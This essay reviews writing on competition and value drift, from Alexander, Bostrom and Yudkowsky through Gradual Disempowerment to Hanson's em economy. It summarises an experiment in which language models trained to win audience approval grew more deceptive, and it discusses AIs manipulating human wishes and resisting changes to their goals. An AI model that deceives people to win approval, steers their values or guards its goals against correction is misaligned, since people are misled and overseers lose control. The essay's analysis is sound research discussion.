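Alexander could accept most of this, because a court that fines cheats is a form of coordination. He and Artir disagree about how far such arrangements can reach. Artir wants many overlapping institutions, each looking after a lake, a street or a city, supported by some altruism. Alexander would reply that outsiders can still undercut the people who run a lake well.

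Whether competitors actually give up what they value is partly an empirical question. One of Alexander's examples is the "race to the bottom", in which governments cut taxes and regulations to attract business. Artir cites research that found no such race in air pollution or environmental certification, but some evidence of one in labour regulation.

Mowshowitz observes that most of Alexander's fourteen examples have turned out far better than the theory suggests. Coffee companies do not keep poisoning their customers, most communities get most people to do their share, and some of America's allies spend so little on defence that America complains. He thinks people who despair about competition tend to assume perfect competition, an economist's model in which many firms sell identical products, newcomers can enter freely and everyone has all the relevant information. In such a market, a firm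 that spent anything extra on decency would lose money, but real firms usually have some room to treat people decently.

He also suggests that people often sacrifice what they value to show others that they are willing to, and that the sacrifice rarely makes them more efficient. He says he has not yet justified this. If he is right, some of the losses Alexander describes would be easier to reverse, because a group that stopped admiring the sacrifice would lose no real advantage.

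Alexander already answers both critics in his essay. He agrees that the present is unusually good but predicts that the reasons for this will disappear. The critics concede much of that prediction. Mowshowitz says the resistance he admires "won't cut it" against an artificial general intelligence or another extremely strong optimizer. Artir thinks rights might restrain uploads as they now restrain people, but leaves uploads and badly designed superintelligence as unsolved problems.

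The critics' evidence mostly concerns traps, which people can often escape if enough of them are trustworthy and care about each other. Selection is harder to counter this way because it could remove the trustworthy people. Still, good institutions also affect who survives. If a court fines every farm that pollutes, the owners who keep their promises no longer go bankrupt. Artir's remedy could therefore work against selection too, provided that the institutions last and cover everyone who can compete.

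### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines what would happen if competitors no longer had to please people. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them could run without human work and thought.

Firms need people as workers, and the wages they pay let people buy what firms make. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

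Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can give its citizens less attention. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, so a state that loses one reason to serve its people may still serve them.

Their argument about culture is closer to value drift. An ideology has always needed human followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going among themselves even if its human followers did badly.

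Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition can do harm even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that does not. Managers who would rather keep their staff must replace them or risk losing too, so selection among companies favours managers who don't mind replacing them. Politics may not help much, because even if a government taxed AI profits and shared out the money, its citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

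People might end up rich but with little influence over what happens, or unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this account assumes AI progress will continue without interruption. Alexander's forecast relies on similar progress. The whole argument depends on this assumption, which has held so far.

Kulveit and colleagues, if they are right, mainly describe a loss of power, in which people could keep all their present values but lose the means to act on them. An upload economy would be different because employers would still need its workers, who would be minds that began as human. Being needed would protect them less than it protects workers today, since uploads on subsistence wages could afford little beyond the hardware they run on.

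### Language models that compete for audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a small version of the process. They had two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose between the two. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the messages on the ones most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

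They then compared each trained model with its original version on new items, and used a third language model to look for harmful content. The table shows the text-feedback results for dishonesty. A win rate of 50% means training gave no advantage.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Dishonest messages before training | Dishonest messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
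| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model's sales pitch, for example, described a watch case as made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common in both models. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

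The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than this. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. It also pairs election figures that come from different models. The "6.3%" means that the model won 56.3% of its contests, not that it sold 6.3% more.

Some of the large percentage increases come from small numbers. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen. The model's win rate was 50.08%, so in this case it became less honest without becoming more competitive, which does not fit the idea of a bargain very well.

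El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education and income instead of biographies. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans. The test did not measure whether people would still prefer a pitch after learning it was false.

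The training resembles selection, since only the winning messages shaped the next version of the model. It therefore supports Alexander's point that competing to please people can fail to serve them. But nobody's values changed in the experiment, and no honest seller went out of business. The simulated customers also couldn't check what they read. El and Zou note that real customers can, and might punish a seller who makes things up, much as Artir expects coffee drinkers to sue growers who poison them.

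## A singleton to steer evolution

Alexander hoped for a power that would stand above every competitor. Ten years earlier, Bostrom had argued that only such a power could keep evolution on a good course. He called it a "singleton", the mathematical term for a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

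The United Nations is not a singleton, because it cannot tax the world's citizens or overrule a great power. Even a world government would not be one if independent space colonies were close enough to compete with it.

A singleton does not have to be a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers and a friendly machine too powerful for anyone to stop. A singleton could also form without anyone in charge if all advanced cultures came to hold basically the same values.

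His most unusual example is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour each other in trade. Once most traders follow it, anyone who doesn't loses most of their customers, so they have a strong reason to join. The code could spread to everyone this way without a police force, provided followers could tell who was really keeping to it. If it were detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world did, it would be a singleton.

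All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems. People living under one might still live as differently from each other as citizens of a liberal democracy do. A machine that enforced only a few background rules might go almost unnoticed. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could also be a permanent tyranny.

He thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, because political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organizations. This is weak evidence, since large empires have also broken up.

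### Why prevention fails

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents. Society could prevent more competitive types from appearing, or it could change conditions so that eudaemonic agents do well.

New types would be fairly easy to prevent if they came only from copying errors. An upload could check each copy against the original several times before running it. Engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would break the machine.

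But agents also change as they grow and learn. Uploads that share modules might find that two modules, each harmless alone, are dangerous when combined. Someone who improves their memory or encounters a new ideology might come to care only about multiplying. To rule all this out, a society might have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and social reform. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

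Prevention would also come too late, because Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would already choose making copies of themselves over leisure. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He still thinks prevention can play a smaller part, for example through laws against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

### Taxing the competition

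The alternative is to change the fitness function, which is the relation between an agent's traits and how well it reproduces. Every society already does this to some extent, because its laws and customs affect who can support a large family. Since fitness depends partly on such rules, Bostrom rejects the complaint that helping eudaemonic agents would mean propping up the unfit.

A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their mental work, but this would be wasteful if outsourcing was the best way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that keep their own faculties. A tax would let outsourcing continue where it saved the most. Suppose an upload can do a job itself for $100 or rent a module for $60. With a $20 tax, the upload would still rent the module. If the module cost $90, the tax would make it cheaper for the upload to do the job itself.

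The earlier example suggests how large such taxes might have to be. In it, type A grew by 10% a week, while type B, which spent some of its output on living well, grew by 9%. A 10% tax on type A's output would cut its growth to 9% and end its advantage. If the two types were equally large and the government gave the revenue to type B, a 5% tax would be enough, and both would grow by 9.5%.

Bostrom's policy only has to restrain agents that would reduce the resources available to eudaemonic agents. He does not want to tax all non-eudaemonic agents out of existence, because many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans.

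The tax office could record the purchase of an arithmetic module, but it would have no purchase to record when an upload deleted its own love of music. If the subsidy were for conscious minds, officials would also need a test for consciousness, which nobody has.

### Why markets might not be enough

People who value a life with some play in it can spend their own money on it, and governments don't usually tax investment just to make people enjoy themselves more. But Bostrom gives three reasons why leaving this to the market might fail.

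One problem is that property may not be secure. More productive agents could rob eudaemonic ones in a coup or through many small attacks, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they would be less productive.

Preferences may also change from one generation to the next. Suppose that in each generation one copy in a hundred stops caring about anything but work, and none ever reverts. After 100 generations, about 37% of the lineage will still care about anything besides work, and after 500 generations less than 1% will. For uploads that copy themselves every few days, 500 generations could pass within a decade.

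Bostrom suggests that "safety pacts" might help with this. An upload could authorize a copy of itself to review each change it made to its mind and reverse any that its earlier self would have rejected. This would apply the idea behind the definition of value drift to a single mind. But a pact would protect only the uploads that signed it, and uploads without one might multiply faster.

The last problem is free-riding. A million people may all want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution will make almost no difference. So they spend their money on other things, and eudaemonic life disappears, even though they would all have been happier with an agreement to pay for it. This applies only to the distant future, because people have ordinary selfish reasons to pay for their own leisure.

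A reader commenting on the guide *Superintelligence 18* suggested a property rule to avoid general poverty. All copies descended from one person would form a "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes and one basic income. The unit could make as many copies as it liked but would have to support them itself, so reckless copying would impoverish only the lineage that did it. Another reader replied that the less efficient units would still have to defend their resources against military, political and software attacks. The first reader admitted to assuming a monopoly of power that enforced the law, and the second answered that this led "back to a singleton scenario".

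### A country that acts alone

A national government could enforce such rules within its borders, but Bostrom argues that selection would then resume among countries. Suppose one country taxes type A and subsidizes type B, so that its economy grows by 9.5% a week. A rival that starts at the same size has only type A and grows by 10%. If those rates held, the rival would be 99 times as large in less than 20 years. The first country might eventually be overrun, or it might foresee the result and abolish its subsidies early.

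Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a historical example of the same kind of pressure. Farmers could get more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. A band that preferred its old way of life could not stop its neighbours from farming.

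Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. But countries can survive with policies that put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions may make their economies less competitive. Assadi suggests that rapid technological change may allow such policies to persist, because no set of practices stays advantageous long enough to take over. If technology eventually stopped advancing, selection would have more time to weed them out.

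The weakest step in Bostrom's argument is the inference that those who grow more slowly will be pushed aside. A country with only 1% of the world's wealth could keep its way of life if nobody could conquer it. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists strong defences as well as a singleton among the ways the future might avoid mass poverty, and Assadi adds close coordination among separate powers. A well-defended country would still lose the race for unclaimed space, so people who consider a shrinking share a disaster would have reason to want a singleton.

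### Joining the winning side

Bostrom suggests that some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning alliance in a war over resources. This raises a difficulty for his own argument, because those agents would survive without anyone planning a singleton. If mind-scanning let agents prove that their commitments were permanent, the alliance could not abandon its eudaemonic members after winning, and they would be safe for ever.

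Bostrom calls this a detour because the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton. It would have no rivals left and would have to control evolution among its members to remain stable. He thinks it would be better to create a singleton directly and avoid the war, which might kill everyone.

Eudaemonic agents would also need to make their bargain early. In the example with no taxes, type B would fall from half the population to 1% in less than ten years. An alliance would have little reason to make promises to such a small group unless the group's members had some rare skill or held a strategic position.

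Bostrom's conclusion that only a singleton could control evolution depends heavily on how broadly he defines the term. If a lasting alliance, a shared set of values and a moral code can all be singletons, then almost anything that ended the competition everywhere would count. His claim is therefore weaker than it sounds. It rules out leaving the problem to separate powers, but it does not show that the world needs a single government.

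### Distant colonies

A singleton that spread into space might be unable to control its colonies. An order to a colony 100 light years away would take a century to arrive, and news of a rebellion would take another century to come back.

Bostrom proposes giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require them to pass the same desire on to their descendants. As technology improved, colonists would have to check their descendants more and more strictly, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could also delay colonizing space until it had the technology to do this reliably.

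But even if each colony becomes less likely to rebel, the expected number of rebellions will rise if the number of colonies grows fast enough. If each of a billion colonies had a one-in-a-million chance of rebelling, a singleton should expect a thousand rebellions. If the number of colonies then grew tenfold while the chance only halved, it should expect five thousand. Loyal neighbours might defeat a few rebels, but probably not rebels that had been multiplying unseen for centuries.

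This proposal is also in tension with Bostrom's case against prevention, in which he doubted that even an advanced society could foresee how growth and learning would change its members. The proposal requires colonists to keep one desire unchanged for perhaps millions of years. A single desire may be easier to protect than a whole character, but designers who could protect one reliably could also prevent many of the dangerous changes he worries about.

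Even a completely loyal empire might meet another civilization. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that the whole problem would then return, because neither side would have authority over the other.

### People, uploads and AI

Bostrom mostly describes uploads, but his argument applies to any agents that differ, pass on their traits and compete for the same resources. Humans pass on traits through genes and upbringing, uploads by copying themselves, and AI systems by copying themselves or helping to design their successors. In each case, some agents that do not enjoy life may be, or may become, more competitive than those that do, and a country that restrains the more competitive agents may fall behind one that does not.

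The type of agent affects how fast values drift and how easily anyone could stop the drift. Assadi observes that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or effectively than people, need not age. It could store its values with error correction, and its operators might be able to reset it if its goals changed. An AI with good values could therefore be a more reliable guardian than a human government. But if an AI became more profitable as its goals changed, the company running it would have a reason not to reset it.

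### Bostrom's later position

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still argues that a world of many powers would not guarantee a good outcome. But he gives more attention to how a singleton might form after advanced AI arrives. For example, one power might make a further breakthrough. If machines were doing research thousands of times faster than humans, a lead of a few days might be enough for that power to take control.

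The powers might also agree to a treaty. An agency strong enough to enforce it against any of them would in effect be a singleton. Its police would need to stay loyal. Bostrom quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who suggested that the agency could copy one carefully tested upload and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before its views had time to drift. Shulman noted that such a force could defend a democratic constitution or a totalitarian one.

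Negotiations could fail even if everyone stood to gain from a treaty. A power might publicly bind itself to refuse any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains, leaving the others to accept 1% or nothing. If two powers did this, they could never agree. Bostrom thinks the result might be a war that produced a singleton, or a conflict that never ended.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning if people developed superintelligence safely and governed it well. He assumes these problems have been solved, and this assumption neither supports nor weakens the case for a singleton.

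Bostrom's recent practical advice is more modest. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government regulation, with shareholders worldwide. He prefers this to a national project or a new international organization, partly because property law is well established and treaties can take years. In 2004 he cited insecure property rights as a reason not to trust the market, but he now hopes that wide ownership will give powerful people a reason to protect those rights.

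Bostrom returns to the old worry about competition in this paper, noting that if one of several companies refuses to make a harmful product, another may make it instead. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He says people should favour worldwide cooperation for the common good whenever they have the chance, and offers his model as a second-best option in case they cannot achieve it. In a preamble to a later version, he adds that he does not have very high conviction in the proposal.

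None of this withdraws Bostrom's 2004 conclusion, which concerned the long run and left what to do in the present as a separate question. The 2025 model is mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and he leaves later arrangements to people who may have superintelligent advisers. If he was right in 2004 that selection among uploads could work very quickly, those people might have little time to agree on anything before selection changed what they wanted.

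## Extrapolated volition as a guide for people and machines

A singleton strong enough to control evolution would still need a goal. If it did whatever its citizens wanted, selection would determine its goals by changing what they wanted. Enforcing its founders' values forever would make their mistakes permanent.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested giving a superintelligent AI a goal that might avoid both problems. He wanted to stop a few programmers from deciding humanity's future. Under his proposal, usually shortened to CEV, the AI would predict what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer, and would act only where those wishes agreed.

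### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is doesn't help Fred by giving him box A, even though he asked for it.

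Fred would accept this as soon as he looked inside the boxes. If he came from an island where nobody had heard of computers, it would be much harder to work out what he would want a superintelligence to do. He would need years of education to answer, and might reject many of his old beliefs along the way. But some of his present wishes already apply. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he had never seen a paperclip.

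### The definition

Yudkowsky describes CEV as humanity's wish under eight conditions. Four of them change the people whose wishes the AI predicts:

1. They "knew more". Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
2. They "thought faster". Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would choose a simpler method after another week's thought.
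3. They "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred plans to kill a man called Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition does not include it.
4. They "had grown up farther together". People develop by talking to and learning from each other, so the AI should predict this too. It could leave out influences that people would not want to count, such as the most tempting trash television.

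The next two conditions cover disagreement. If the predictions diverge because humanity has not yet made a choice, the AI should leave the options open. If people's wishes conflict, it should consider how strong and settled those wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. He gives no formula, but if each person in the larger group cared one unit and each person in the smaller group cared seven, the smaller group would prevail by 70 units to 60 per hundred people.

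The last two conditions apply the method to itself. Before counting a desire, the AI would check whether the person would want that desire to count. Fred, for example, might ask the AI to ignore his hatred. People could also choose to revise or replace the whole method.

### Uncertainty, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky thinks the AI should be more cautious when its predictions are uncertain ("spread") or when a person's wishes contradict each other ("muddle"). For example, a person's wish is muddled if they would reject a banana they had but complain about not having one.

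"Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would agree only after a long education, and at a long distance, they would find the volition incomprehensible.

All three should weaken the case for making something happen more than the case for preventing something. Suppose the AI predicts, with 80% probability, that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot understand. The AI should not make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. The same reasoning could protect leisure or consciousness while people are still unsure how much they value them, because both might be hard to recover once lost.

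Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules within two days. If changing the rules required broad compromise, people might never manage to replace a bad set. He decided the rules probably belonged in a later system, and he left both versions in the paper to show that he was still working on it.

### Why it is only a starting point

CEV is meant to find out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be another AI, a constitution, a legislative procedure or nothing at all. Yudkowsky leaves out even a bill of rights, because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. Humanity's extrapolated wishes could add a bill of rights later.

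For similar reasons he rejects a system that gives each person their own extrapolated wish. Individuals acting separately could not redesign the rules that govern how they affect each other, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A collective process could still decide to let individuals go their own way.

He hopes that CEV would give people room to grow up without running their lives for them. It might set a few simple background rules and deal with emergencies. As people's actual decisions came closer to what they would want on reflection, their votes could take over.

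### Why it covers human change as well as AI error

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to discover mistakes its programmers could not see, but his method can also distinguish good changes in human values from bad ones. His later and fuller statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, counts a change as progress if it would come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A related page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, treats the result of such changes as what people mean by "right".

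An AI could not discover people's extrapolated volition by forecasting what they will believe in a thousand years. Its own actions would influence those beliefs, and even if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally made themselves permanently blissful while trying to modify their brains.

Selection is not on Yudkowsky's list. If a value spreads because the people who hold it have more children or earn more money, that gives nobody else a reason to adopt it. However, people can still endorse on reflection a change that began with competition. Most would endorse literacy, for example, even if factory owners paid for schools because they needed workers who could read. CEV would reject only the changes that had nothing but competition or accident to support them.

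### A century of shrinking leisure

In a hypothetical country, 900 people love leisure and 100 care only about work. Leisure-loving couples have two children each and working couples have four. Everyone marries within their own group, and children take after their parents. If a generation lasts 25 years, after a century the newest generation will include 900 leisure lovers and 1,600 workers. The workers' share will have risen from 10% to 64% without anyone changing their mind.

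Suppose most of the founders also approved of beating children, but their descendants gave it up after learning how much harm it did. The table compares what three methods would recommend a century later.

| Method | Public holidays | Beating children |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Abolish them | Ban it |
| The founders' values, frozen | Keep them | Allow it |
| The founders' extrapolated volition | Keep them | Ban it |

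Following the majority would allow both changes, and freezing the founders' values would block both. Extrapolated volition would allow only the change on beating children, because the founders would have stopped beating them if they had known the facts, while nobody had given them a reason to stop valuing leisure. This assumes that they would still value leisure after reflection. If they learned that the workers led happier lives, they might decide to give it up.

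Following the founders' extrapolated volition might mean protecting holidays from a majority vote, or paying leisured couples to have more children, much as Bostrom would subsidize minds that keep their own faculties. It would not have to mean forbidding large families.

The result depends heavily on when people use the method, however. If nobody used it until the end of the century, the AI would start with a population that was 64% workers. These workers could learn exactly how leisure had declined and still not want any, just as people still like sugar after learning why evolution gave them a taste for it. The remaining 36% might care enough to save their own holidays, but the AI might have no reason to restore what the country had lost.

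CEV can therefore screen out only drift that occurs after its starting date. Earlier selection has already shaped the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, including us.

### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would start by extrapolating the volition of everyone alive when the AI begins its work. Arbital defends this as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on because it stands out. Living people can object if someone leaves them out, and they will have to live with the result. If it would be right to also consider animals or the dead, the extrapolated wishes of the living can include that. Giving every mammal a permanent vote would be harder to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

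A reader commenting on the page doubts that giving equal weight to everyone now living is such an obvious choice. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. The reader also points out that equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

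Uploads would make this dispute much worse. If each copy counted as a person, someone could make enough copies just before the extrapolation to outvote the rest of humanity. The "citizen unit" suggested for basic incomes, in which all copies of one person share a fixed number of votes, would prevent this, but somebody would have to choose that rule before the extrapolation began.

The method of combining wishes could also give a small group too much power. Arbital discusses a version of Bostrom's "parliamentary model" in which representatives bargain, and a randomly chosen one gets complete control if bargaining fails. In 2023 Yudkowsky added an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If bargaining fails, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which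 is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was enough reason to reject random dictatorship as the fallback.

### When human nature can be edited

The examples so far involve values that change through births and upbringing. Genetic engineering, brain implants and the editing of uploads could change them much further. This creates the mutable values problem, in which an AI that has to satisfy human wishes can also influence those wishes.

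Suppose the AI's rule is to give people whatever they want each year. It could follow that rule perfectly by gradually persuading them to want things that are easy to supply. Each year's population would be satisfied and would approve of the next small change, but after enough changes, people might want nothing we would recognize as worthwhile.

One response is to ignore values that come from damage, such as addiction, terror or lies. This would rule out the crudest manipulation but would not identify a person's natural values, because every upbringing shapes a child somehow. The AI could instead use the values people had just before it existed. But those people would have had little experience of editing minds, and their first reactions might not be a good guide.

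A firmer rule would tie the AI's goal to present human nature, for example by counting only wishes that fit our existing genes. This would limit drift but give one generation a permanent veto. Even if our descendants had good reasons to disagree, the AI would treat their attempts to change its goal as a threat and try to stop them.

CEV offers a partial solution because the AI starts from one fixed population and can predict how much freedom those people would want to give their descendants. Yudkowsky guesses that they would choose a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later system even if people change their minds. CEV could therefore lead to lock-in, but only if those people would choose it after reflection.

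Yudkowsky also warns against judging a future by whether it shocks us. Many Americans in 1800, including most abolitionists, would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000. He expects any good future to contain something that horrifies us.

This solution depends on using CEV before the editing has gone far. Otherwise the fixed starting population will already have edited values. If uploads could change themselves in days, as Bostrom's scenarios allow, there might be little time to do this.

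### Reflection can take different paths

Two copies of the same person might start with identical values, read the same books in a different order and end up disagreeing, even though both could say they had reflected carefully. After visiting a slaughterhouse, one might become a committed vegetarian, while the other, having already learned to dismiss such distress as sentimental, might keep eating meat.

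Yudkowsky accepts that this can happen. He says that if Fred learned enough to design an AI, chance events along the way would probably affect which AI he designed. The AI cannot avoid this problem by asking what Fred would think if he were wiser, because it first needs a definition of wisdom. It has to start with Fred's present ideas, work out what he would think if he knew more, and then use that more informed Fred's idea of wisdom for the next step. A different first step could lead to a different result.

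The programmers' definition of volition could have the same effect. Yudkowsky says different definitions might lead to different endpoints, each looking best by its own standards. He would accept this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That is reasonable if all the endpoints are good, but we need some other judgment to tell whether they are.

His main answer is that the AI should act only on what the paths have in common. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes him as saying that where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them itself.

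Keeping options open requires action when selection is under way. In the leisure example, suppose that half of the founders' possible paths lead them to keep valuing leisure and half to prefer work. If the AI did nothing because the founders were undecided, differences in birth rates would determine the outcome. To preserve the choice, the AI would have to ensure that enough leisure lovers remained for people to choose leisure later. Yudkowsky's greater readiness to prevent losses would support this, but others might see it as siding with the leisure lovers.

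### If there is no answer, or a bad one

Yudkowsky insists that the AI must not force an agreement if people turn out to want nothing in common, even after reflection. The programmers may then try another plausible definition of "want", but they should consider few alternatives, look only for agreement and accept one that is good enough. If that fails too, the project should stop. The AI should call a programmer or shut down safely if people's wishes are too chaotic to predict.

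Arbital is more optimistic about disagreement. People could disagree forever about pizza toppings, and the AI could leave those alone while still protecting everyone from a paperclip-making machine. If the AI found no agreement even about that protection, Yudkowsky would suspect a bad definition of volition.

Shutting down makes sense as a precaution against a faulty AI, since humanity would be no worse off than before. It is less reassuring as a response to value drift, because competition would continue and a second attempt would start from a population whose values had drifted further.

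People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of humanity would remain selfish on reflection and allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. He suggests that a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and good sense, might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project. The judge could not ask for changes, because that power would amount to control of the future.

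Even a yes-or-no check has a drawback. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system and looked at its plans, they might have rejected a good future because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. But without the check, a technical mistake could have killed them all.

Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI would first work out everyone's extrapolated volition. It would then work out that of the project's contributors, who could only accept or reject the first result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. The contributors would vote again, and a second rejection would end the attempt. This protects against a selfish majority, but it gives a small group a veto that most people would not have.

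### The proposal in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky no longer presents CEV as a goal for the first superintelligence. A LessWrong copy of the Arbital page, edited by Yudkowsky and others and last updated in August 2023, still describes it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals. He thinks the first such AI should perform limited tasks under human direction, and that CEV might suit a second one after the immediate danger has passed. In 2023 he added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to deliberate.

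Others have looked for alternatives. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* discusses the limitations of CEV and other earlier attempts to direct a superintelligence. The LessWrong page lists a December 2025 proposal by Roger Dearnaley to base an AI's understanding of human values on evolutionary psychology instead.

The idea remains popular as a way to judge possible futures, though people now often use the term for what a single person would want on reflection. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that even a dictator would probably want a world full of happy people once he no longer needed to hold on to power. He concludes that Americans should worry less about a foreign ruler's values and more about a future without human values. Several readers were unconvinced. One replied that some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake, and that a selfish ruler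 might hoard most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life. It is just as uncertain whether ordinary people's values would converge any better.

AI researcher Max Harms proposes a simpler first goal than CEV. In *0. CAST*, Harms argues that developers should aim only for corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility should be easier for an AI to learn than the whole of human values. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that almost nobody had tested the idea in practice. A corrigible AI might be safer to build, but it would not protect against value drift among the people in charge of it. If they stopped caring about leisure, the AI would help them eliminate leisure.

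## Hanson's opposing view: too little selection is the danger

Bostrom and Alexander fear what strong selection would do to the things people value. Hanson, who raised the parity objection in 2023, finds a highly competitive future acceptable. Since 2024 he has also argued that rich societies are already in trouble because selection on their cultures is too weak.

### Poor uploads with lives worth living

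In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for its life to be worth living. Each new copy lowers lawyers' wages, until only the upload willing to accept the lowest wage still agrees to be copied. Most lawyers are then copies of that upload. They are poor, but they share the original's view that such a life is better than none. Hanson compares the original to parents who have children when they could have kept their money and leisure.

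He also expects selection to change attitudes to death. A copy that runs out of money loses its hardware, and uploads who dread this would avoid risky ventures. Those who thought it little worse than forgetting a drunken party would take more chances and multiply faster. He does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, since leisure that improved their work would survive, but "frills" that added nothing to long-term productivity would disappear.

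*The Age of Em* makes this life sound fairly pleasant. In passages that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a review for Econlib (2016), Hanson says uploads would work most of the time but need not feel hunger, pain or exhaustion. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging. He says poverty would hurt less than it does in rich countries, because nearly everyone would be poor. Another review, Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), questions whether such uploads would deserve charity more than people living today, since most uploads seem comfortable.

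Hanson also notes that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would feel better about a child's future poverty after hearing this.

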